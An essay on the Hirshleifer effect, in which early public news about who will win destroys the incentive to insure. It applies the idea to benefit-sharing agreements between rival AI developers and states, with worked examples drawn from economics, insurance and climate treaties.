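# The Hirshleifer effect and benefit-sharing agreements among rival AI developers

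## Rival AI developers and the idea of sharing the gains in advance

A benefit-sharing agreement is an arrangement made in advance for whoever gains most from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to pass part of the gain to others. Proposals include the windfall clause, a developer's binding promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large; the merge-and-assist pledge, a developer's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to success and help it instead; and the resource-sharing treaty, in which states agree to divide future AI-derived resources whoever pulls ahead. These agreements resemble insurance. The parties don't know which of them will do well, so each can benefit by promising to give up some of its gains if it wins in exchange for something if it loses. If news reveals the likely winner before they sign, that party has little reason left to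 agree. Economists call this lost opportunity the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

The parties to a sharing agreement could be companies or states. As of late 2026, the companies with the most capable systems are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The two governments are also rivals, and each can restrict, fund or take over the companies on its territory, so the commercial and national races are hard to separate. The fullest recent treatment of early sharing deals is *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper takes the United States and China as its main example because the stakes between them would be so high, but the same reasoning could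 cover companies, smaller states or coalitions.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe the route by which people in this debate usually imagine one developer gaining far more than its rivals. AI systems that greatly outperform humans could quickly build better versions of themselves, and in some scenarios whoever controls the first such system would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to determine the future alone. They also describe less dramatic ways that gains could become concentrated. Machines that replace human labour would move income from wages to capital, which fewer people own, and automated surveillance could let a regime keep more of a country's output for itself. They claim only that extreme concentration is more likely in such a transition than in ordinary times, not that it will happen. The AI policy researcher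 Miles Brundage was more doubtful, in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it reaches a certain level, and look less sensible if building it is a long, incremental process. The disagreement matters here because rivals who stay a few months apart and split the market have much less to insure than rivals of whom one will take nearly everything.

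### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Insurance is worth buying only for a party that is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The usual reason for risk aversion is that extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty.

A small example from Forethought shows what this implies. Two parties, A and B, face two equally likely outcomes. In one of them A ends up with 100 units of resources and B with 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each therefore expects 62.5 units on average. Now suppose that the value (or "utility") each party places on its resources is the square root of the amount, so that 100 units have a value of 10 and 25 units a value of 5. Four times the resources bring only twice the value. The gamble is then worth

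0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

to each of them. A sure 56.25 units would be worth the same, since the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. That figure is the gamble's certainty equivalent: the sure amount a party values exactly as much as the gamble. It lies 6.25 units below the average, and the gap measures how much each party would pay to be rid of the risk.

They don't have to give up anything, however. If A and B agree beforehand to split the total equally whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units in both cases, which has a value of about 7.91. Both are better off than with the gamble, even though the total resources are the same. Both are right to sign, although one will regret it afterwards, as a homeowner might regret buying insurance for a house that never burns down.

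The whole gain comes from valuing resources by their square root. If each party valued its resources in proportion to their amount, the certainty equivalent and the equal split would both be worth 62.5, and there would be no reason to sign. The case for signing therefore depends heavily on whether AI developers and governments are risk-averse about the prizes in question. Bostrom and colleagues think that most actors are risk-averse about wealth and probably about power too, because most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none, although the average is one life either way. This is persuasive for individuals but less obvious for a company, whose shareholders may also own stakes in its rivals and so care mainly about the average. *Superintelligence 28* adds that people's currently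 diminishing returns to resources should make compromise easier, but that returns might diminish less in future if resources could buy something like extra years of life instead of entertainment that nobody has time for.

Parties can reach a deal even when their attitudes to risk differ, and the differences can even help. In another of Forethought's examples, the size of the total is uncertain. Annie and Bob are equally likely to have 100 units each or 10 units each. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob cares about orders of magnitude (his utility is the logarithm of his resources), so he values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units or so, which is his certainty equivalent. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small. This raises Annie's average to 66 and Bob's certainty equivalent to about 35.5. A developer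 that doesn't mind risk could in principle sell this sort of insurance to one that does.

### Public and private information, early and late agreements

All of this assumes that neither party knows how things will turn out. Public or private information can change that. Public information is news that all parties receive and know the others have received, such as a test result that a developer publishes. Private information is news that only one party has, such as a result that the developer keeps to itself.

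Suppose A and B both learn, before signing, that A will get the 100 units. A would now give up 37.5 of them for nothing by signing, so it refuses. The deal can also fail if only A has seen the news, because A will then want to sign only if it is about to receive 25. If B knows that A has looked, B can infer from A's willingness that B would lose by signing, so B should refuse whenever A accepts. If B doesn't know that A has looked, B may sign a deal on which it can only lose. Secret knowledge is a realistic worry among AI developers. Forethought warns that a party might find it relatively easy to secretly amass the technologies it would need to break away from the others.

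An early agreement is one that the parties sign before they learn who is ahead, and a late agreement is one that they sign afterwards. The boundary is blurry in practice, since the odds may drift from even to lopsided over months or years. Forethought sketches the two extremes. In one, the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while neither is sure which of them would otherwise dominate. In the other, they make no deal, one power pulls ahead, and the loser ends up with nothing because it is too late to negotiate. According to *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom similarly thought it good to begin collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit more from it, but hard, because few people yet regard the project as important.

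An agreement is still possible after one developer has won. The winner may share out of generosity or to avoid a fight, but sharing will no longer insure it against losing, and the terms will reflect what each side could do to the other without a deal.

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will commit before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with the wealth. Early in a race, the parties are likely to be unsure who will win, which makes a deal easier to reach. They are also likely to be unsure what the prize is worth, which can make the deal a bad one.

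### The veil of ignorance

The idea that people agree on rules more readily, or more fairly, when they don't know which position they will occupy is much older than the debate about AI. It is best known as the veil of ignorance, and economists and philosophers have used it in importantly different ways.

The economist John Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the most welfare. He sketched the argument in 1953 and took it up again in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Imagine an observer who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of landing in each position in whichever one they pick. If the observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, they rank gambles by the average of the possible utilities, weighted by probability. With *n* positions, a society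 is then worth

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

to the observer, where each *u* is the utility of the person in that position. Choosing for oneself in ignorance therefore comes to the same thing as choosing the society with the highest average utility. As Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, recounts, William Vickrey had published a short version in 1945, but Harsanyi's 1955 version made the ignorance deeper: his observer might receive another person's tastes along with that person's income. Mongin doesn't think the argument gets all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism. Among other problems, it is a further assumption, and a contested one, that someone who knows nothing about their position should treat every position as equally likely.

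Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejected that assumption and reached a different conclusion. His parties sit in an "original position" in which they know general facts about economics, politics and psychology but almost no particular facts. They don't know their class, talents, values, generation or even their own aversion to risk, so they couldn't work out a certainty equivalent. Rawls argued that nobody in this position would accept a lasting loss merely because others gained more. They would choose equal basic rights, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, in particular the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Rawls's veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin", because Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which person they are.

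Harsanyi and Rawls can disagree when redistribution shrinks the total. Suppose one rule leaves half the people with 100 units each and half with 25, as in the earlier gamble, while a second leaves half with 49 and half with 36. With square-root utilities the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, so Harsanyi's observer picks the first rule. Rawls's parties would pick the second, since the worst-off get 36 instead of 25. (This simplifies Rawls, who was concerned with rights and opportunities as well as income.) But if sharing doesn't reduce the total, an equal split gives everyone 62.5, and both would choose it. Much of their dispute therefore doesn't matter for rivals dividing a fixed prize. It matters again if sharing would reduce the prize, for instance by weakening the incentive to develop the technology.

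Harsanyi (1975) replied that judging rules only by their worst outcome (maximin) would lead to absurd decisions. Whatever its merits for a theory of justice, his approach of weighing outcomes by their probability seems the better model for AI rivals, who can estimate at least rough odds of winning and presumably do.

In a third use of ignorance, the one closest to the AI case, people know who they are but not how later decisions will affect them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) try to explain how self-interested people could agree on rules for making collective decisions, such as what share of a group must consent before it acts. If the share is small, others can easily impose costs on you. If it is close to everyone, each member can hold out for better terms and bargaining becomes very slow. A rational person wants the rule that minimises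 the sum of these two costs. When people choose the rule, though, they are uncertain about their "own precise role" in the later decisions. They can't tell whether they will win or lose any particular vote and expect to do some of each, so they favour rules that serve an average member well, much as card players might if they settled the rules before the first hand.

Buchanan and Tullock thought it unlikely that a person could rig the rules in their own favour. The person would have to foresee which issues would come up and how the votes would go, expect the advantage to outweigh the harm on other issues, and still get everyone else to agree. But Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that members of a dominant group who know they are dominant would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that give weaker groups an equal say.

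Bostrom and colleagues apply Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" to real uncertainty about AI. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and since most actors are risk-averse about wealth, they would generally benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues add that some locations are less probable than others, which departs from Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. The ignorance is only partial, because each developer knows its own staff, computing power and recent results, and a country without an AI industry knows that it won't win. Forethought expects agreements to come closer to maximising total welfare when the ignorance is spread more evenly, and expects bargaining power to decide more of the terms once parties learn their positions.

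Rival developers have real interests at stake, unlike the hypothetical parties in Rawls's original position. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anybody. The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the original position is only a way to discover what we already have reason to accept. But a signed treaty or contract is supposed to bind, and the winner would have to hand over money or control. Every party therefore has a reason to look for information about its prospects before signing, and to refuse if they look good.

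Real ignorance is also temporary. Anyone can enter Rawls's original position at any time by reasoning as if they lacked the excluded facts, and no news can spoil the exercise. Buchanan and Tullock's voters are partly safe because they face a long series of decisions, and losing one is little evidence that they will lose the next. A race for advanced AI may have only one result that matters, and once the rivals know it, they can't go back to not knowing. What happens to an agreement that rests on their ignorance if that ignorance ends early?

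## The Hirshleifer effect: how early news removes the reason to insure

### A and B hear the result early

If someone announces the result before A and B sign, the agreement fails, and both are worse off on average than if they had signed first. In the earlier example, an equal split signed before the result was known was worth about 7.91 to each party. After an early announcement, the winner keeps its 100 units, worth 10, and the loser has 25, worth 5. Each party has an even chance of winning, so its expected value before the announcement is 7.5, the same as if no agreement had been on offer.

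The announcement doesn't destroy any resources. A and B still have 125 units between them, and the winner is better off than it would have been under the agreement. The loss exists only before the result is known, but that is when both parties have to decide whether they want an early announcement. Neither should want one, because each could give up as much as 6.25 of its 62.5 units (the gap between the average and the certainty equivalent) to delay the announcement until they had signed, and still be no worse off. Together they could give up 12.5 units, a tenth of the total.

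Different terms wouldn't rescue the deal. Suppose that the winner gives the loser *x* units. Before the result comes out, each party compares

½√(100 − *x*) + ½√(25 + *x*)

with 7.5. Any transfer between 0 and 75 units beats that figure, and 37.5 is the best. Once A knows that it has won, it compares √(100 − *x*) with 10 instead, and no transfer passes. B would still gladly accept any of them. According to *Relational Communication* (2019), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris clarified in 2016 that this is how extra information can do harm in general: it can add to the conditions that an outcome must satisfy before people will go along with it, and so leave fewer outcomes within reach. Without news, a deal only has to suit A on average. With news, it has to suit A when A has won and also when A has lost.

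### Hirshleifer's corn economy

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) is about the broader question of how much it is worth to know something early. Most economists at the time thought that private inventors and researchers do too little research because others can copy their results. Hirshleifer pointed out that there is also an incentive to do too much, since someone who learns a fact first can profit from others' ignorance of it, even if the fact is of no use to society.

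His example has only one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units this year. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 units if it is bad. People value corn by its logarithm, so each person's expected utility is

ln 100 + 0.6 × ln 200 + 0.4 × ln 80 = 9.5370.

They can trade claims on next year's corn, such as a promise of one unit in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Since they are all identical, nobody trades, and prices settle where everyone is content to keep what they have. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of present corn and a bad-year claim 0.5.

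Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. Their 80 units of bad-year corn will never exist, but nobody else knows this, so they can sell claims to that corn for 40 units of present corn. That buys another 133.3 units of good-year corn, giving them 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If they learn that the year will be bad, they can sell their good-year claims in the same way and have 200 units instead of 80. Averaged over the two possibilities, their expected utility rises to 10.2100. It rises further, to 10.8830, if they put all their wealth into the right claims at the old prices, publish the news, and sell some of the claims once prices have moved. A person with secret knowledge therefore has a good reason to publish it, but only after trading on it.

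If everyone hears the news at the same time, nobody can profit from it. Everyone wants to sell the worthless claims and nobody wants to buy them, so prices change immediately and people keep the corn they started with. Expected utility is 9.5370, the same as without the news. When only one person had the news, that person's gains came entirely from everyone else. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people should pay nothing for the news.

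Public news causes no loss in this first example, because everyone will have 200 units or everyone will have 80. Nobody can insure anybody else, so there is no agreement for the news to prevent. The loss appears once people have different endowments. If some own more good-year corn and others more bad-year corn, an announcement changes the price of what they hold, making one group richer and the other poorer. Nobody knows beforehand which group will gain, so the prospect of an announcement adds a second gamble, over who will be rich, to the original uncertainty about the harvest. Hirshleifer argued that risk-averse people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, as A and B would.

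Economists named the effect after Hirshleifer, although he wasn't the first to notice that information could have a negative value. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with that observation and says that Hirshleifer formalised the argument in a model of a whole economy.

### News before signing and news after

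The harm depends on whether the news arrives before or after people trade. Hirshleifer found that once people have traded, their different endowments no longer matter, because they have already arranged their holdings to suit themselves. They then have no reason to seek or avoid news that is useless for production. Likewise, if A and B have signed and the agreement holds, an announcement that A has won leaves each of them with 62.5 units. Whether the agreement would hold is a separate problem, since A now has a reason to walk away. Hatchondo quotes another economist, Marshall, who also concluded that news has no value if it arrives after people have insured against it but is harmful if it arrives before, and that people can afford to pay to suppress or delay the harmful news.

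Hirshleifer thought the harmless order of events was more realistic. Trading and research both go on continuously, so at any moment prices probably already reflect public information. This is plausible for corn or company shares, but much less so for rival AI developers, who have no market in which to sell the risk of losing and would need to negotiate a single, unusual contract. The harmful order, which he treated mainly as an illustration, may be the normal one for them.

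Trading in interest-rate futures, contracts whose value depends on later rates, offers some evidence that people rush to insure before news they know is coming. The US Federal Reserve usually announces its rate decisions after meetings on published dates, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates without waiting for the next meeting. Hatchondo reports that Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy futures trading on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the two surprise cuts. They concluded that the surprises might have made people worse off, if some of the missing trades would have been insurance. Trading volume doesn't show whether they would have been, because it includes both banks protecting themselves and speculators placing bets. The early cuts may also have done good in other ways.

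### When better information makes everyone worse off

*The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) extends the result beyond the simple example of A and B by proving a strong version for competitive markets. Suppose that an economy has a "representative agent", meaning that its total demand for corn in good and bad years is the same as if a single hypothetical person owned everything. Better information then makes every actual person worse off, although the hypothetical owner is indifferent to it.

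Someone who owned both A's and B's prospects would have 125 units whichever of them won, and wouldn't care when the result came out, but A and B each care a great deal. An official who judged an early announcement by its effect on total resources would therefore see no harm in it, although both A and B would have given up some resources to prevent it. The same problem affects claims that a disclosure about AI is harmless to "humanity" because it doesn't change the total.

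Hatchondo lists three situations in which, according to Schlee, better information typically reduces everyone's welfare: the total is certain, some people don't mind risk, or the economy has a representative agent. A and B are in the first situation. Annie and Bob are in the second, since Annie doesn't mind risk and insured Bob against a small total. If they learn the total before they sign, one of them would have to pay and get nothing in return, so they don't sign. Annie's average falls from 66 back to 55, and Bob's certainty equivalent falls from about 35.5 back to 31.6. Parties who always do well or badly together, as Annie and Bob do, can therefore still lose from early news if they differ in how much they mind risk.

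These results are about markets, and a treaty between two governments isn't a market. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) describes a result by Campbell (2004) that is closer to the case of a treaty. Campbell considered any allocation that people would still accept after hearing the news, whether or not a market produced it. He showed that with complete markets (where people can insure against every possible event), for each allocation available with better information, there is another, available with worse information, that everyone would prefer beforehand. The problem arises because each party can refuse after hearing the news, so it doesn't depend on competitive prices.

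### News that people can use

In all the cases so far, the news only tells people who will be rich. Real information usually also helps someone make a better decision, and this can outweigh the lost insurance. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this benefit the Blackwell effect, after the statistician David Blackwell. A person deciding alone can't lose from free information in expectation, because they can ignore it. The Hirshleifer effect arises because other people respond to the information too.

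Hirshleifer added production to the corn economy. Each person can now give up one unit of corn this year to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but has to choose whether the extra corn will grow only if the year is good or only if it is bad. Without news, everyone chooses the bad year, when corn is scarcer. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they switch, and the investment isn't wasted. In his example this raises expected utility only slightly, from about 9.539 to 9.547, because the investment is small. Private news doesn't improve production. A person who secretly knows that the year will be good still invests in bad-year corn, because they can sell the claims to other people before anyone finds out that they are worthless. With public news, the gain from better investment has to be weighed against the risk-sharing that the news prevents.

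Hirshleifer then extended the argument from foreknowledge, meaning early knowledge of something everyone will learn anyway, to discovery, where a fact stays hidden unless someone looks for it. His example was an alloy with a very high melting point that would make nuclear fusion cheap. The obvious way to find out whether such an alloy is possible is to do the research. AI development involves both kinds of knowledge. Everyone will eventually see who leads, but developers learn about their own chances by building and testing systems, so they can't stop producing this news without stopping the work. The same tests may also show which methods are worth pursuing and which are dangerous, so a complete ban on sharing results would usually sacrifice a lot of useful knowledge to protect an agreement that nobody has signed yet.

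In *The Two Faces of Information*, Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) model people who each own some capital, such as a machine, without knowing how productive it will be. Owners can't sign a contract that pays out if their capital turns out badly, but they can respond to the risk in two ways. They can sell the capital before anyone knows its quality and buy small pieces of everybody else's, or they can find out the quality and adjust how much they work, which doesn't require anyone else's help. If the quality becomes public, people can adjust their work, but trade stops, because using other people's capital is costly and buyers will no longer pay enough to persuade owners to sell. Whether the news is good overall depends on whether adjusting work helps people more than trading capital does.

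In that model, people always use the information if it is available, even when everyone would be better off if nobody had it. Hiding it isn't enough to produce the best result, because people still sell too little of their capital. They ignore the benefit to others of having more capital to spread their risks over. Similarly, rival states might keep a sharing treaty possible by concealing their progress from each other, but concealment alone wouldn't bring them to sign one. News might also help the state that is behind to prepare, for example by investing in its defences or buying shares in foreign AI companies. If these preparations work well, it has less need for a treaty.

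Gottardi and Rahi consider another limit on the effect, which is that real markets don't offer insurance against everything. In their main example, two people face a large risk and a small risk, each of which helps one of them exactly as much as it hurts the other. They can trade two assets that let them insure against most of the large risk but none of the small one. To cover the small risk, they would have to trade in one direction or the opposite one depending on how the large risk turns out, which they don't yet know.

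Suppose full insurance against the large risk would add 400 points to each person's welfare, full insurance against the small risk would add 100, and the assets deliver 90% of the first benefit. Without news, each person gains 360 points from trading. If both learn in advance how the large risk has turned out, they lose these 360 points but can now insure against the small risk, which adds 100, so each is 260 points worse off. If they instead learn how the small risk has turned out, they lose nothing, since they had no way to insure against it, and they can now insure fully against the large risk, which adds the remaining 40 points for each.

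Gottardi and Rahi show that this is typical. If there are enough possible outcomes and few enough assets, in almost every economy of this kind some change in the available information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. They also show that a planner limited to the same assets and information could almost always make everyone gain from the change. The harm therefore comes from how people trade after the news, not from the knowledge itself.

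I think the most important qualification for AI is that news can only destroy an opportunity to share risk if the opportunity existed. Rival developers and governments have hardly any established ways to insure each other against losing. If they wouldn't have signed an agreement before the result came out, an early result doesn't deprive them of any insurance, and they might as well have whatever other benefits it brings.

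### The horse race

This argument gives rivals a reason to delay public news until they have signed, but Hirshleifer thought an opposing force was probably stronger. People often disagree about the odds, and someone who disagrees with the market in effect believes they have private information. They expect public news to prove them right and make them money.

His example is a horse race, which he treats as research into which horse is fastest. Suppose a race costs $100 to run and society gains only $5 from knowing the answer, through better breeding. An owner who is sure his horse is the fastest expects to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But if several owners are equally sure about their own horses, they can split the cost, and the race goes ahead. They can't all be right, and together they spend $100 to learn something worth $5 to society.

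Overconfident rivals may not want insurance. If A and B each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each values the gamble at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. An equal split offers only 7.91, so both refuse it even without news. Early news therefore can't spoil a deal between them, and it might make one possible if it made them less optimistic.

In Hatchondo's model, rich and poor people own shares in the same risky asset. The rich mind risk less, so they ought to insure the poor by buying the asset from them. But nobody knows how many people are rich, and each person guesses from their own situation. Poor people assume that many others are poor too, so they attribute a low price to other people's fear of risk rather than to a bad asset. This makes them too optimistic about the asset, and they don't sell enough of it. As people receive more signals about the asset, their opinions move closer together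 and they trade more. The Hirshleifer effect is still present, because the signals also settle part of the uncertainty, and either effect can be larger. Hatchondo notes that if everyone received the same signals instead of private ones, his model would become one of those that Schlee studied, and better information would reduce welfare.

### Two other ways that news does harm

The Hirshleifer effect is easy to confuse with adverse selection, which happens when one side knows more than the other, as when only A had seen the result and B had reason to refuse any deal A accepted. In an example from *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), an insurer can buy news about whether a customer will suffer a loss. It wouldn't offer a policy if it knew the loss was certain, so the customer learns something from receiving an offer. As a result, the insurer isn't willing to pay for the news,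 whatever the initial odds of a loss.

Publishing the news removes adverse selection, because nobody knows more than anyone else, but it causes the Hirshleifer effect, because nobody is uncertain about the result. Hatchondo describes models with both features, in which more precise information brings less informed people back into the market but leaves them less risk to share. If A secretly knows that it will lose, publishing this protects B from a bad contract but doesn't give A and B a good one. Before signing, B needs evidence that A doesn't know the result either.

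News can also do harm by upsetting coordination, even when no insurance is involved. According to *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that public information can move people's actions further from the truth if they care enough about matching each other and already have fairly precise private information. The 2025 paper gives a variation in which Ann wants to match both the facts and Bob's action, while Bob also wants to match Carol's. A signal that Bob and Carol share can pull Bob away from the facts and leave Ann worse off, even though she has the signal too. A public ranking of AI systems could do similar harm if governments joined a race mainly because they expected each other to react to the ranking. Signing a sharing agreement beforehand would help only if it also changed how governments reacted.

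### The conditions that the effect needs

Early news about who will lead in AI prevents a worthwhile agreement only if all of the following are true:

- At least one party is risk-averse about what is at stake.
- The parties differ, either in how well they would do in each outcome or in how much they mind risk.
- They would have signed an agreement if the news had come later. This requires a contract that covers the risk, some confidence that the winner will honour it, and rivals who aren't all sure that they will win.
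- The news reaches all the parties before they sign. If only one of them hears it, the problem is adverse selection.
- The news changes the odds enough for the likely winner to prefer no agreement to any terms that the others would accept.
- The news isn't worth more for other purposes, such as choosing better research or preparing for a loss, than the insurance it prevents.
- Nobody can make the winner share after the result is known.

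## What happened when news came first in insurance, climate treaties and vaccine pooling

### Genetic tests

People can sometimes find out whether they are likely to need insurance before they buy it. A test for a harmful mutation in the BRCA1 gene shows whether a woman has a much higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer than usual. Hatchondo mentions a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had the hereditary form of these cancers. Of those surveyed, 57% declined a free test, and they gave the possibility of losing their health insurance as one reason. Quaid and Morris found similar behaviour among people who could have had a free test for Huntington's disease.

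Fear of losing insurance probably wasn't the only reason people refused genetic tests. Huntington's disease has no cure, so many people might prefer not to know whether they will develop it. But BRCA1 carriers can have more frequent scans or preventive surgery, so anyone who refused that test to protect their insurance gave up valuable medical information.

Whether a test leads to the Hirshleifer effect or to adverse selection depends on who sees the result. If applicants must show it to the insurer, people with bad results can buy cover only at a price that reflects their higher risk. If applicants can keep it private, people with bad results buy a lot of cover at the ordinary price, insurers raise the price to pay for the claims, and some low-risk people stop buying. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla, in *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected*, compare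 these two rules, which they call disclosure duty and consent law. In their experiment, far fewer people took the test under disclosure duty.

Some governments have chosen to risk adverse selection, at least in health insurance. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic tests to set premiums or refuse cover, although it doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. In Britain, insurers have agreed with the government to ask only about tests for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance.

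Adverse selection may do less damage than theory predicts. *Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab* reports an experiment in which insurers could offer only a full-cover policy. In theory, every low-risk customer should have left the market, but only some did. In a second experiment, insurers could also offer partial cover, which should have brought the low-risk customers back, but it made no significant difference.

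Someone who declines a genetic test can still insure against the risk because they don't know the result. AI developers can't stop testing, so their main choice is who else sees the results.

### What it costs to reprice health insurance every year

Many health insurance policies last only a year. Someone who develops diabetes in March is covered until December, but the next year's insurer can see the diagnosis and charge more, if the law allows it. Economists call this danger reclassification risk. The Hirshleifer effect recurs here because each diagnosis arrives after one contract and before the next, and the person has no insurance against the rise in premiums. The news is public, since both the customer and the insurer know the diagnosis.

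*Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015) estimated how much this costs, using three years of health-plan choices and medical claims from a large American employer. The company had replaced its plans and made everyone choose again, which helped to reveal how much people would pay to avoid risk. On average, the estimates imply that a household would just accept a coin toss in which it could win $1,000 or lose $693. Software from Johns Hopkins predicted each person's medical costs for the coming year from past diagnoses and spending.

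Handel and colleagues then simulated a market of 10,372 people aged 25 to 65. Competing insurers sold two plans, one covering about 90% of medical costs and the other about 60%, and everyone had to buy one. When insurers had to charge everyone the same price for a given plan, sicker people preferred the 90% plan, which made it expensive, and healthier people left it until everyone had the 60% plan. Adverse selection cost a person with a steady income $619 a year, the amount they would have paid to be able to buy the 90% plan at its average cost for the whole population.

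The alternative was to let insurers sort people into four groups by health and charge each group a different price. More people then bought the 90% plan, but their premiums changed with their health. This was much worse for a 25-year-old who doesn't know how their health will develop. Someone with median risk aversion would have paid $3,082 a year until age 65 to have the single price instead. This is about five times the cost of adverse selection, and about half of the population's average medical spending.

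These figures come from a simulation based on one employer's staff and depend on its assumptions. The loss is smaller for people whose incomes rise with age, because health-based pricing charges them less while they are young and poor. This advantage disappears if insurers can also set prices by age. Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney had found much smaller losses. Handel and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sick people in that study always being able to switch to a cheap plan, and partly to the study's limit on premiums and its use of a young, healthy population over only two years.

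When insurers must charge everyone a single price, they can't act on a person's diagnosis, though they may know it. When everyone must buy a plan, healthy people can't leave the market. Together, these two rules have much the same effect as an agreement made before the news arrived. A government can therefore prevent much of the harm from early news if it can force lucky people to stay in the pool. Nobody could force the United States and China to stay in a pool, but either country could force its own AI companies to, for instance through taxes.

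### Deadlines for flood, crop and storm insurance

Insurers also use deadlines to make people sign before the news arrives. In the United States, a new policy from the National Flood Insurance Program normally takes effect after 30 days. Farmers have to buy federal crop insurance by a sales closing date, which for corn in most of the Midwest is 15 March, before planting. Private insurers usually stop selling or increasing cover for wind damage when a named storm threatens an area.

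In the last case, the news is public. Suppose an approaching storm has a 20% chance of destroying a $300,000 house, so a fair premium would be $60,000. A risk-averse owner might still want the policy, but few could afford it, and the insurer could face claims from a whole town on the same night. People who bought cover in January still have it at the price they agreed to then.

The flood programme's waiting period deals with both public and private news. A forecast of heavy rain is public, but the programme's premiums don't change with the weather. Without the waiting period, homeowners could hold off buying until a bad forecast, and the programme would lose money just as if they had secret information. The waiting period also discourages people from buying because they have noticed a risk the programme doesn't know about, such as a blocked drain.

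Crop insurance also involves both private and public information. Farmers know the condition of their own fields better than insurers do, while everyone can read a drought forecast. The most common policies insure a farm's revenue, and those for corn base their reference price on futures prices during February. The terms therefore reflect public news about prices, but most of the news about the summer's weather comes later.

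Deadlines for buying insurance work partly because the risks recur. Someone who misses the date can buy cover for next year, and insurers have decades of records to help them choose a date when little news has arrived. A race to build advanced AI has no such yearly cycle, and some news about who is ahead comes out almost every week.

### Do countries join climate treaties more readily before they know who gains?

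Climate treaties are closer to the AI case because states negotiate them without an insurer, and nobody can make a state join. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes a disagreement about when to negotiate. Cooper suggested in 1989 that countries come together only after they have largely resolved the uncertainty. Young argued in 1994 that agreement is easier before countries know which of them will win or lose, because that knowledge hardens their positions.

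Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, supported Young's side with a formal model. Three countries first decide whether to join a treaty to reduce pollution, then decide how much to cut. Every cut benefits all three, whether or not they join. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider considers only itself. The countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. If they negotiate before they find out, all three join. If they first learn who benefits most, the treaty never includes all three, and sometimes there is no treaty.

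A numerical example shows why. Suppose three countries gain 1, 2 and 3 from each unit of emissions cuts, whoever makes it, and cutting *y* units costs a country *y*²/2. A country outside the treaty gains most by cutting as many units as its own benefit per unit. Each member cuts as many units as the members' combined benefit per unit. If all three join, each cuts 6 units at a cost of 18, for a total of 18 units.

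| Country's benefit per unit of cuts | Its payoff if all three join | Its payoff if it leaves and the other two stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Average | 18 | 17 |

If the countries already know their positions, the one with the least to gain leaves the treaty. The other two can't keep it going, because the country with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 inside it and 10 if there were no treaty. All three then act alone, and their average payoff falls from 18 to about 9.7.

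If the three countries decide whether to join the treaty before they know their positions, and learn them before deciding how much to cut, each expects 18 from the treaty and 17 from leaving, so all three join. If they learn their positions only after making their cuts, a country outside the treaty would have to base its cuts on its average benefit of 2. Each country then expects 18 whether it joins or not, so all three join only if we assume that indifferent countries join.

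The governments in this model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, so the harm isn't lost insurance. But as with A and B, a deal that everyone would accept before learning their positions fails once one party knows its own.

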